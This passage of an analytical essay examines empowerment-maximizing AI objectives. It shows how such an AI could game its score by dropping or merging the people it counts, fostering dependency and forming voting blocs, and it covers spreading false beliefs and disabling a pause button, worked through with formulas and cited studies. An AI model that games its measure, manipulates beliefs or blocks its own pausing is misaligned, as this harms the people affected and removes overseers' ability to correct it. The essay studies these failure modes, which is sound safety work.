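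Even if the list permanently names Ana and Ben as separate individuals, the assistant can still restructure how each depends on the other, which changes how much each can do and therefore the score. Any rule that prevented this would also rule out ordinary help, such as the shared calendar. But a permanent list of individuals does remove the incentive for some restructuring. When the assistant has to count Ben as a person, taking away his heater lowers its score by 0.17 instead of raising it by 3.

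### What a shorter list is worth

The AI can often raise P most by removing someone from the list. With Ana and Ben at 1 bit each and ξ = 1, dropping Ben raises P from 0 to 1, so an AI that lists only the living would record that gain if he died. If the AI instead keeps him on the list with 0 bits after his death, the sum is ½ + 1, and P falls from 0 to −0.58.

Ben has zero bits if the outcome of everything that might have mattered to him is now certain. If two outcomes are still equally likely and he can't influence which one occurs, he has −1 bit at ζ = 2, and P falls further, to −1.32.

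Removing Ben from the list raises P by exactly as much as making him all-powerful would, because either way his term no longer adds anything to the sum. To reach a P of 1 with both people on the list and equally powerful, the AI would have to give each of them four dependable options instead of two.

The AI gains most when it drops the least powerful person from the list, because the formula gives that person the most weight. The same weighting protects them while they are on the list. If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has none, removing Ana raises P from −0.17 to 0, while removing Ben raises it to 3. The gain is larger in a community where the AI has already helped nearly everyone. With nine people at 10 bits each and one at 0, removing the tenth person raises P from −0.01 to 6.83.

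| People on the list | P before | Person removed | P after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 1 bit | 0 | either | 1 |
| One with 3 bits, one with 0 | −0.17 | the one with 0 | 3 |
| Ten with 1 bit | −2.32 | any | −2.17 |
| Nine with 10 bits, one with 0 | −0.01 | the one with 0 | 6.83 |

The AI can gain this way without anyone dying. An assistant that counts the residents of a flat would gain if Ben moved out, and one that counts active users would gain if he stopped using it. Adding people lowers P. A third housemate with 1 bit would reduce it from 0 to −0.58, even if the newcomer took nothing from Ana or Ben. A plain sum instead rises with every extra person who has some control, and a mean rises when anyone below average is removed. Heitzig and Potham's fixed set avoids all of these incentives as long as the AI can't alter the set and keeps scoring the people in it after they die.

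### What happens to people left off the list

Yang and colleagues show experimentally how an assistant can affect a bystander whose empowerment isn't part of its score. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of simulated rooms on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point and receive a new goal elsewhere. An assistant that can move boxes learns by trial and error, over episodes of 50 steps, either to maximize the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, or to help the user reach a goal that the assistant infers.

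The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, maximizing the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
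| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment did less damage once they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that this ability gave the assistants more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for assistants that could move any box, with or without freezing. The choice of objective therefore seems to matter more as assistants become more capable.

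Some of the harm came from active obstruction. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal square and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because the user never had a goal in that corner. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, but this counts as disempowerment because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander.

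Including the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective helped only in part. When Yang and colleagues tested a plain sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in about half of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced it. The bystander also reached more goals, while the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but they note that no weighting is obviously correct and that the method requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do.

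These results show that it matters who is counted. The user and the bystander remain separate throughout, and the researchers decide which of them enters the score, so the results don't show an AI reshaping the units. But they suggest what would happen if an AI could change the list of people it counts. Once it had dropped Ben, he would be in the bystander's position, and any further loss of his control would not lower the AI's score.

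### Whether regrouping is cheaper than helping

None of the formulas includes the effort the AI spends, so whether changing the units is easier than ordinary help depends on the setting. Ordinary help gets steadily harder, because bits are logarithms. At ξ = 1, raising P by 1 means doubling the number of dependable options that Ana and Ben each have. When they have 1 bit each, counting them as one household raises P as much as two such doublings, in a single step.

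The difficulty of that step depends on when the model treats people as a household. If it groups people who share an account, the AI only has to set up a shared account. If it groups people according to marriage or company registers, the AI would have to arrange a marriage or a merger, and finding Ana and Ben six more options each would probably be easier. Regrouping is therefore most likely to be easier than adding options when the model bases its units on cues that are easy to produce, such as similar behaviour, and the AI has already provided most of the options it easily can. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured the effort involved.

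There is better evidence that an optimizer can find unexpected ways to raise measured control. Ji and colleagues built agents with two parts. One part learns skills with distinguishable results, and estimates empowerment at each position from how reliably those results can be told apart. The other learns to reach positions where the estimate is high. In Crafter, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, although nobody rewarded them for building. They changed their surroundings because doing so raised their estimated empowerment. However, these agents were increasing their own empowerment in a game that involved no people.

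*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* has a worked example that is closer in structure. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two settings in the grid determine whether each kind of object earns or loses a point. The designers want only diamonds. The highest-scoring plan is to change the settings so that both earn a point, and then collect everything. This is a calculation of what an ideal optimizer would do. A real system might never discover the plan, so the paper says that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

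### Soft optimization, short horizons and resistance

Under Heitzig and Potham's soft maximization, the probability that the AI picks an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value in bits and β sets how strongly the AI favours higher values. This could make the AI less likely to exploit a flaw in how it counts people than if it always picked the highest-valued action, but how much less likely depends on β.

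Suppose the AI could relabel and had 101 possible actions. One would permanently merge Ana and Ben in its model, raising P by 2, and the other 100 would change nothing. If the parameters for aversion to dips and to uncertainty are both 1, Q also rises by 2. At β = 1, the AI would be four times as likely to choose the merger as any other single action, so the probability of a merger would be about 4 per cent. At β = 5, it would be 1,024 times as likely, and the probability would be 91 per cent.

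A low β weakens the AI's preference for real help as much as its preference for changing the units. If the special action instead gave Ana and Ben one more bit each, Q would rise by 1, and at β = 1 the AI would choose it only 2 per cent of the time. Small probabilities also accumulate, so an AI with a 2 per cent chance of making a permanent change at each decision has a 64 per cent chance of making it within 50 decisions.

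A short planning horizon partly protects against slow restructuring. An AI that looks only a few steps ahead has no reason to spend years uniting the members of a family or firm. But it could still relabel people if a single action changed how its model counts them. Heitzig and Potham also have a good reason to want a long horizon, since they want the AI to avoid disempowering people in the far future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and the same parameters as before, a regrouping that took 50 steps and then raised P from 0 to 2 would still raise the long-term value by 0.87 bits.

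People might also resist. Ben would presumably complain about losing his heater, and an AI that predicts human behaviour would have to take his complaint into account. Disempower-Grid doesn't show how much difference this makes, because its simulated people follow fixed rules and don't learn to respond to repeated interference.

Evidence from real conversations gives some reason to doubt that people reliably object. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, lead them to make value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, the assistant wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users gave higher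 approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This suggests that users' approval is a poor safeguard against losing control, although the study didn't measure control in bits, and approving of a conversation isn't the same as accepting a loss of options.

Resistance may also affect which changes an AI prefers. If it expects Ben to fight the controller but welcome a shared account, the shared account is the easier way to make the two of them look like one household. The AI might also influence how people respond to one another. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about what others will do when accurate beliefs would make it harder for those people to achieve their goals. To discourage this, they suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what its own model predicts.

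## Making people depend on the AI

The central controller makes Ben depend on Ana for his heating. An assistant can also make people depend on itself. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal assuming that the AI is present and acts as it plans to. Their measure therefore includes everything the person can attain with the AI's help, and it doesn't show how much of that would remain if the AI stopped working.

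*Dependency* is the control a person has with the AI minus the control they would have if it vanished. Vanishing here means that the AI stops acting at once, while everything else stays as it is, including the person's skills and anything the AI has already built or repaired. A large dependency isn't necessarily bad. To see whether it is, we also need to know how much control the person would have had if the AI had never been there. The *gain* is how far their control with the AI exceeds that baseline, and *erosion* is how far their control after the AI vanishes falls short of it. It follows that

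dependency = gain + erosion

Suppose Ben has 1 bit of control over where he can get to in town, and any one of three kinds of help would raise it to 3 bits. Glasses let him read the signs and leave his eyesight as it was. A route-finding assistant gives him directions, but he forgets the streets he used to know. A teacher shows him the streets and then leaves.

| Help | Control with it | Control if it vanished | Control if it had never been there | Dependency | Erosion |
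|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Route-finder | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Teacher | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The gain is 2 bits in every row, so an AI that scores only Ben's present control has no preference among the rows. An AI that looks further ahead has no preference either if it expects to always be available.

Most people depend on glasses, banks and many other things in the way the first row describes. They can also depend much less on a particular supplier than on the service it provides. Someone without any bank would struggle to pay rent, but losing one bank matters less if another will open an account for them the next day.

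Losing a skill isn't always a reason for concern either. Sharma and colleagues don't consider somebody disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but now have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if it distorts the person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Measuring control in bits, by contrast, would count this loss as erosion, because the person would be worse off than their ancestors if the satellites failed. But few people would want an AI to prevent it regardless of the trade-offs.

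An AI could cause erosion without aiming to. If the route-finder can give Ben 3 bits today and teaching him would take a month, an AI that discounts the future will give him directions instead. However, Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, although they offer this as an intuition rather than a derived result. Teaching can also be worthwhile while the AI is present, if it lets people do things that the AI can't do for them.

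Some kinds of help also last without the AI. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulation to raise the power of a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The person could then go through the door whether or not the robot still existed.

### Evidence from people who use AI

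Today's AI assistants can weaken people's unaided performance within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants in total, all in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

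The other two experiments, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension, followed the same plan. The table shows how the two groups did on the final three problems. The effect size is the difference between the groups' solve rates, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after losing the AI | Solved, never had the AI | Effect size | Skipped, after losing the AI | Skipped, never had the AI |
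|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment screened people with an unaided pretest, so its smaller effect is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping in that experiment was not statistically significant.

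How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that the type of use caused the difference. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed school students' later work without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

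The comparison group had practised on a dozen problems, so some of the gap is learning the AI group missed rather than ability it lost. Both count as erosion, because the baseline is what people could have done if the AI had never been there. Liu and colleagues tested people right after one short session, so nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts or whether it grows with daily use.

Conversations outside the laboratory give less direct evidence. In the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the time to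 send each message. Some users who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why, but one possible reason is that different people began to give feedback. The data also don't measure dependency as defined above, because they can't show what these users could have written on their own.

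OpenAI and Anthropic did not train these systems to maximize human empowerment. The two studies therefore show that people can come to depend on an AI without that objective, but not whether the objective would make the dependence better or worse. An empowerment-maximizing AI might give more hints and fewer answers if it expected people to need the skill later.

### Counting the person and the AI as one

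Heavy reliance could also lead the AI's model to treat a person and their assistant as a single unit, so that the AI's control would count as the person's. Suppose an assistant can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits of empowerment, and nothing Ben does affects which one it chooses. Ben and the assistant would have 10 bits as a unit, although Ben contributes none of them.

If Ana has 1 bit and the AI counts Ben as a separate person with 0 bits, P is −0.58 at ξ = 1. If the AI counts Ben and the assistant as one unit, P is 0.997. Ben may actually have less than 0 bits. If the assistant picks among the 1,024 outcomes at random, Ben's goal-attainment power at ζ = 2 is −10 bits, ignoring delay and the state he starts in, and P is about −10. The same situation can score nearly 1 or about −10, depending on whether the AI counts Ben and the assistant as one unit.

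The unit's 10 bits don't indicate who makes the decisions. The next table compares three arrangements, all of which leave Ben with 0 bits if the assistant vanishes.

| What Ben decides | Ben's control | What the assistant decides beyond that | Control of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Which half of the outcomes the assistant picks from | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The exact outcome, which the assistant then brings about | 10 | 0 | 10 |

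Ben's dependency is highest in the last row, where he would lose the most if the assistant failed, but this is also the only row in which he gets whatever he asks for. In the top row his dependency is 0 because he has no control to lose. Low dependency therefore doesn't prove that a person is in charge, so the AI also has to measure Ben's own influence. The users who sent Claude's messages word for word may have been close to the middle row, since they could still decide whether to send them, but nobody has measured this.

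One could reply that Ben and his assistant really are one agent. The best-known argument for drawing the boundary so widely is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It describes Inga and Otto, who both want to see an exhibition at a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries, then walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, they see no reason to exclude it because it happens outside.

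Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, he can easily find the information, he trusts it without checking, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary. They also think that one member of an unusually interdependent couple could play the notebook's part for the other.

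Otto could lose his notebook, but Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga can lose access to her memory too, for instance when she is drunk or asleep. They argue that what matters is whether the information is generally there when needed, and they conclude that Otto is best regarded as a system that includes the notebook. On this view, the definition of dependency is wrong to judge Otto's control by imagining him without his notebook. Taking it away would be like removing part of his brain, and nobody judges how much control Inga has by imagining her without a memory. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies this view to current AI and describes building such hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature.

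Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that being closely connected to something doesn't make you part of it. They call the assumption that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerves that control a muscle aren't part of the muscle, and a mathematician's pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4. Adams and Aizawa say that supporters of the extended mind first need a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they concede that psychology hasn't settled on one. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of a stop sign or a written word, doesn't come from social convention.

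They also cite evidence that brains process information differently from devices such as cameras and DVD players, which can't handle language or recognize faces in varied conditions. AI systems now do both, so those examples are much weaker, but the objection about coupling doesn't depend on them. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that some supporters of the extended mind think a tool becomes part of the mind through the role it plays, while others require the person to handle it physically. Embedded cognition, a rival view, holds that people think with the help of tools but that the tools are part of the environment, not the mind.

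Engineers face a similar choice when they model somebody using a computer. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) discusses who the agent is in this case. One of its models treats the person and the computer as two agents, each part of the other's environment.

For an AI that maximizes control, the philosophical dispute matters more with an assistant than with a notebook. Otto's notebook takes no actions, so he can bring about the same outcomes whether we call it part of him or part of his surroundings. An assistant does act, so counting it as part of the person adds its actions to the person's total. One could accept everything Clark and Chalmers say about Otto's beliefs and still refuse to credit Ben with choices he didn't make.

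Using their criteria to decide which units to count would also create a bad incentive. An AI that gained by merging with Ben would have a reason to become something he always consults, can easily reach and never questions. Those are good qualities in a notebook he wrote himself, but if he never questions an assistant that makes choices, he loses one of the few ways he could still influence the result.

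### Making the AI plan for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest limiting dependency by making the AI assume that it will break down. They place the AI's learned model of the world inside a second model, which adds a fixed chance at every step that the AI stops working, either permanently or for a while. The AI then has to take into account what people could do without it. They don't give an example, but a simple one shows how the assumption changes the AI's choice.

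Suppose the AI is helping one person and must choose between two policies, with all three aversion parameters (ξ, η and ρ) equal to 1. Policy A gives the person 4 bits if the AI keeps working and 0 if it fails. Policy B gives them 3 bits if it keeps working and 1 if it fails. There is only one moment to consider, and the AI fails with probability q. Long-term power, L, is then minus the logarithm of the expected value of 2^(−I), so the AI prefers the policy with the smaller expected value:

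A: (1 − q)/16 + q

B: (1 − q)/8 + q/2

A is smaller when q/2 is less than (1 − q)/16, which means when q is below 1/9.

| Assumed chance of failure | L under policy A | L under policy B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 5% | 3.19 | 2.80 | A |
| 1/9 | 2.58 | 2.58 | neither |
| 20% | 2 | 2.32 | B |

Much of the protection comes from the extra weight the formula gives to bad outcomes. An AI that only maximized the expected number of bits would choose A until the chance of failure reached one half. Under the formula, that limit is 1/9, and it falls to 1/65 with ρ = 2 and the other parameters unchanged.

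A well-built AI might fail far less often than that. If it planned with its true failure rate, it could correctly conclude that A is better, and the more reliable it became, the less reason it would have to preserve people's ability to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham therefore have the AI assume a failure rate based on how far ahead it looks. The assumed chance of failure per step should be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor, so for γ = 0.99 it should be more than 1 per cent.

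This threshold is easier to understand if the failure is permanent. When the chance of failure per step equals 1 − γ, about half of the total weight that the AI gives to future moments falls on those after it has failed. If policies A and B offered the same bits as before at every step, the AI would choose A only at an assumed failure rate below about 0.13 per cent per step. Heitzig and Potham's minimum is eight times that, so the AI would choose B.

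The drawback of this protection is that B gives the person 1 bit less for as long as the AI works. The protection also doesn't distinguish an assistant that obeys Ben from one that ignores him, because Ben has 0 bits after a failure either way. If the AI counts Ben and the assistant as one unit, the assumed failure therefore gives it no reason to prefer obedience.

Heitzig and Potham propose a second safeguard for a different danger. The AI assumes a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and try to reduce human power, which they model by reversing the sign of its score from that point on. This gives the AI a reason to avoid arrangements in which a corrupted version of itself could do great damage. Giving one assistant control of Ben's heating, bank account and front door would then be much less attractive to the AI, even if the assistant never broke down.

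### Dependency and the pause button

The more people depend on an AI, the more power they lose when they switch it off, and an AI that maximizes their power will take that loss into account. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case with one person and an AI that has a pause button and a destroy button. The person has y bits of power while the AI is active and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. The difference, d = y − x, is the person's dependency on the AI. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can choose whether the AI runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The AI can disable either button.

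Destruction is permanent, so the AI usually disables that button unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to press it. Pausing is reversible, and the AI often allows it. Let p be the probability that the person has the AI paused at any later step. If x and y are both large, disabling the pause button becomes attractive when

p · γ · d > 1

The pause button adds 1 bit at every step, but it removes d bits in the share p of steps that the AI spends paused. γ discounts that loss because a pause takes effect one step later. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the AI kept the button enabled as long as p was no more than about 1/11 (9 per cent), close to the 10 per cent that the formula predicts.

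That condition may understate the problem. The proof scores the person's power by raising the number of bits to a negative exponent, while the paper's main formula for long-term power raises 2 to minus the number of bits. With ξη = 1, the main formula leads to a different condition, which Heitzig and Potham don't give:

p · γ · (2^d − 1) > 1

The two conditions are equivalent when the gap is 1 bit but soon differ as the gap changes. The table shows how much of the time the AI would accept being paused at γ = 0.99.

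| Dependency d (bits) | Highest p, published condition | Highest p, main formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The gap can widen because the AI gives more help or because the person can do less alone. Suppose Ben has 5 bits with the assistant and 4 without it. The assistant then leaves the pause button enabled however often he uses it. If his own abilities decline until he has only 2 bits without the assistant, but still 5 with it, then under the main formula the assistant disables the button when it expects to be paused more than 14 per cent of the time.

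Disabling the button then removes a reason for the assistant to protect Ben's remaining abilities. While it can be paused, its score depends partly on x, since Ben will sometimes have to manage without it. Once it can no longer be paused, its score depends only on y, unless the designers have made it plan for failure. The earlier choice between policies A and B also affects how readily the assistant would disable the button. Policy A leaves a gap of 4 bits, and by the main formula the assistant would disable the button if it expected to be paused more than 7 per cent of the time. Under policy B, the gap is 2 bits and the threshold is 34 per cent.

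Heitzig and Potham are not sure that refusing a pause is undesirable, because their AI would refuse only when this increased total human power. But the AI estimates that increase itself, and it could be wrong. In the 2025 version, they write that a robot might disable the pause button if it "considers itself very empowering". People have most reason to pause an AI when its estimates are wrong, yet in the model, the button is worth 1 bit whether the AI is working well or badly.

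## Joining people into blocs and splitting groups apart

An AI can change how people depend on one another as well as how they depend on it. Suppose the assistant in Ana and Ben's flat orders them a shared dinner of either curry or pizza, but only if they name the same dish. Neither knows what the other will say, and each is equally likely to want either dish. Ana and Ben therefore each get what they want half the time, so each has a goal-attainment power of log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit, at ζ = 2 and ignoring delay.

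The household does even worse. If the housemates have no way to agree on a dish, each names one at random, and any particular dish arrives only a quarter of the time, so the household's power is log₂(1/16 + 1/16), or −3 bits. The assistant then suggests a "follow the first" rule, under which Ana names a dish and Ben repeats it. The household can now have either dish whenever it likes, which raises its power to 1 bit, but Ben has no say in which dish they get.

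| Who chooses the dish | Ana's power | Ben's power | P for two people (ξ = 1) | Household's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each names one independently | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Ana names one and Ben repeats it | 1 | −1 | −1.32 | 1 |
| The winner of a coin toss names one and the other repeats it | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.83 | 1 |

An AI that scores the household has no reason to prefer the coin toss to Ana's permanent lead. An AI that scores Ana and Ben separately with P prefers the coin toss because P penalizes inequality. But it also prefers Ana's lead to no rule, and it counts no loss for Ben. Ben gets the dish he wants half the time in either case: without a rule, when Ana happens to name it too, and under her lead, when she happens to want it. Goal-attainment power depends only on how often he gets what he wants, not on whether he had any part in the choice.

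Empowerment does reflect the loss. Ben's choice carries half a bit of information about dinner when the two choose independently, and none when he repeats what Ana says. With the coin toss he has half a bit again, as long as the record of the outcome includes who won. Oddly, though, the household as a whole has 1.5 bits without a rule and only 1 bit with one, because "no dinner" counts as a third outcome that the pair can bring about. An AI that maximized the household's empowerment would therefore have an incentive to keep the disagreements.

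### Coordination that people want

Coordination is often worth having. Two drivers who meet on a road and pick sides at random can pass each other only half the time, whereas a rule to keep left lets both through every time. Each driver gives up a choice that few people care about and keeps the choice of where to go. Coordination can also give workers bargaining power. If an employer can manage without any one of ten workers but not without all ten, a single worker who threatens to stop work has no influence over pay, but the ten together may have a lot. An AI that refused to help people form blocs could not help these workers gain that influence.

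To tell these cases from Ben's, it helps to ask whether each member keeps some influence over what the bloc does and whether a member can leave. Under "follow the first", Ben has no influence. He can still leave by naming his own dish, though half the dinners then fail again. If the assistant starts taking orders only from Ana, he loses that option. A union that votes gives each member a little influence over decisions about pay, whereas a worker on their own had none. In a union of 101 people, one member's vote decides about 8 per cent of ballots if the others vote at random.

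Interpreting the answers takes some judgement. Nobody can opt out of the rule about which side of the road to drive on, and a single driver has almost no influence over it, but it does little harm because it decides so little. Workers might reasonably agree to be bound to a strike for a while, because it would rarely succeed if they could drop out on the morning it began. Losing influence or the ability to leave matters more when a bloc decides more of its members' lives, and none of the formulas measures how much a bloc decides.

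A bloc could also pass on both counts and still rest on false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham think their AI might spread such beliefs in coordination games, and in dilemmas where people acting on their own would produce a bad result for nearly everyone. Suppose a strike works only if all ten workers join, and each would join if they expected the others to. An AI could falsely tell each worker that the other nine had already signed up. If they all believed it, they would all join, and the claim would become true. In a dilemma, where each person does better by breaking an agreement that the others keep, the AI would have to maintain the false belief for as long as it wanted the agreement to last.

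The workers in this example keep their votes and can leave, so asking the two questions doesn't reveal the problem. Heitzig and Potham offer the prediction as a hypothesis and don't analyze it formally. They expect that their proposed penalty for inaccurate beliefs would also encourage the AI to share its model of people's behaviour with those people.

### Two voters who merge

Voting is the best-studied case of people gaining power by joining together. In a weighted voting game, each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. A voter's power often differs from their share of the weight. For instance, if a proposal needs everybody's support, a voter with one vote can block it as easily as a voter with fifty. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) uses the two standard measures of voting power,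 the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices.

Suppose a third housemate, Cara, moves in, and the three decide things by majority, with one vote each. To calculate the Shapley–Shubik index, consider every order in which the voters could join a proposal's supporters one at a time. The voter who brings the total up to the quota is pivotal, and each voter's index is the fraction of orders in which they are pivotal. Here the quota is two votes, so the second voter to join is always pivotal. Each person comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

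The Banzhaf index ignores order and counts the groups that a voter would turn from losing to winning by joining. Ana could join nobody, Ben, Cara, or both. Her vote is decisive in two of these four cases, when exactly one of the others is in favour. One version divides by the number of cases, which gives ½, the probability that Ana's vote is decisive if the others each vote by tossing a fair coin. Another version divides by the sum of all three voters' counts, which gives 2/6, or 1/3.

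Now suppose Ana and Ben merge into a bloc with two votes. The bloc wins every vote, so Cara's vote never matters. The next table compares the indices with the two measures in bits, calculated for people who vote without knowing how the others will.

| Measure | Each of three voters | Bloc of Ana and Ben | Cara after the merger | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
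| Banzhaf, as a share | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf, as a probability | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Goal-attainment power | 0.17 | 1 | −1 | 0.51 | 0 |

An AI that maximized the plain sum of empowerment would gain by encouraging this merger, even though it shuts Cara out completely. So would an AI that maximized P and counted the bloc as one unit, since P rises from −1.42 to −1.32 at ξ = 1. If the AI has to count three people instead, P falls to −1.92 when Ana and Ben toss a coin to decide who controls the bloc's votes, and to −2.17 when Ben always follows Ana.

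Voting theory usually leaves out what happens inside a bloc. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, explains that the second player in a merger stops being a player and "sits on the shoulders" of the first, present in every group the first one joins. This is the same as "follow the first", so we can't tell from the bloc's index whether Ben has any say in it.

Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, distinguish voluntary merging from annexation, in which one voter takes over another's votes. Merging is advantageous if the bloc has more power than its members had in total. For annexation, the bloc only needs more power than the annexer had alone, because the annexed voter no longer counts. The central controller on Ana's phone is closer to annexation, since she gains control of Ben's heater and he gets nothing in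 return.

Annexing someone never lowers the annexer's Shapley–Shubik index, but it can lower the annexer's Banzhaf index when that index is measured as a share of the total. Aziz and colleagues also found cases where annexing a small voter raises the annexer's Banzhaf share more than annexing a large one. An AI that scored only the head of each household would in effect treat each merger as an annexation, and if it used the Shapley–Shubik index, it would never count a merger as a loss to the head.

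### Dividing credit without rewarding mergers

An AI would have less reason to form blocs if a merger never changed the combined credit of the people who merged. Game theorists call this property collusion neutrality. It resembles merge-neutrality, except that merge-neutrality applies to the whole score.

In the table, the Banzhaf index as a probability has this property. Ana and Ben have ½ each before they merge, and the bloc has 1. The property holds for any two voters and any quota. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used it to characterize the index, and Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, give a modern statement of the result. The Banzhaf value, which extends the index from votes to other kinds of cooperation, is the only measure that is neutral when two players merge and that, when there are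 only two players, gives each what they could achieve alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating.

However, the Banzhaf probabilities of all three housemates add up to 1.5 before Ana and Ben merge and to 1 afterwards, because Cara's falls from 0.5 to 0. An AI that maximized the sum for all three would therefore lose by merging Ana and Ben, while one that counted only Ana and Ben would be indifferent. The neutrality also holds only when two agents merge. If all three housemates merge, their combined total falls from 1.5 to 1, because Cara has no power left to add once Ana and Ben have merged.

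Could another measure keep the total fixed as well? van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that none can without giving credit to people who make no difference. The theorem concerns three conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to what everyone can achieve together.
- Collusion neutrality: a merger of two players leaves their combined credit the same.
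- Null player: anyone who never makes a difference gets no credit.

The housemates' majority vote shows why the conditions conflict. Let a, b and c be the credits for Ana, Ben and Cara. If Ana and Ben merge, Cara's vote never changes the outcome, so she gets nothing and the bloc gets the full credit of 1. Collusion neutrality then requires a + b = 1. The same reasoning for the other two pairs gives a + c = 1 and b + c = 1. Adding the three equations gives 2(a + b + c) = 3, so the credits total 1.5, but efficiency requires them to total 1.

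Each way out has a drawback for an AI that uses credit as a measure of control. With the Banzhaf value, the total credit is no longer fixed. The Shapley–Shubik index and the averaging that gave Ana and Ben 0.70 bits each over the living-room temperature both keep the total fixed, but a bloc can then get more credit than its members had separately. If the AI drops the null-player condition instead, it may have to ignore what people can do. In an earlier discussion paper, van den Brink showed that a linear measure with the other two properties must divide the total according to weights that somebody sets in advance. Cara would keep her third after the merger even though her vote was worthless, so the AI would have no reason to protect her from it.

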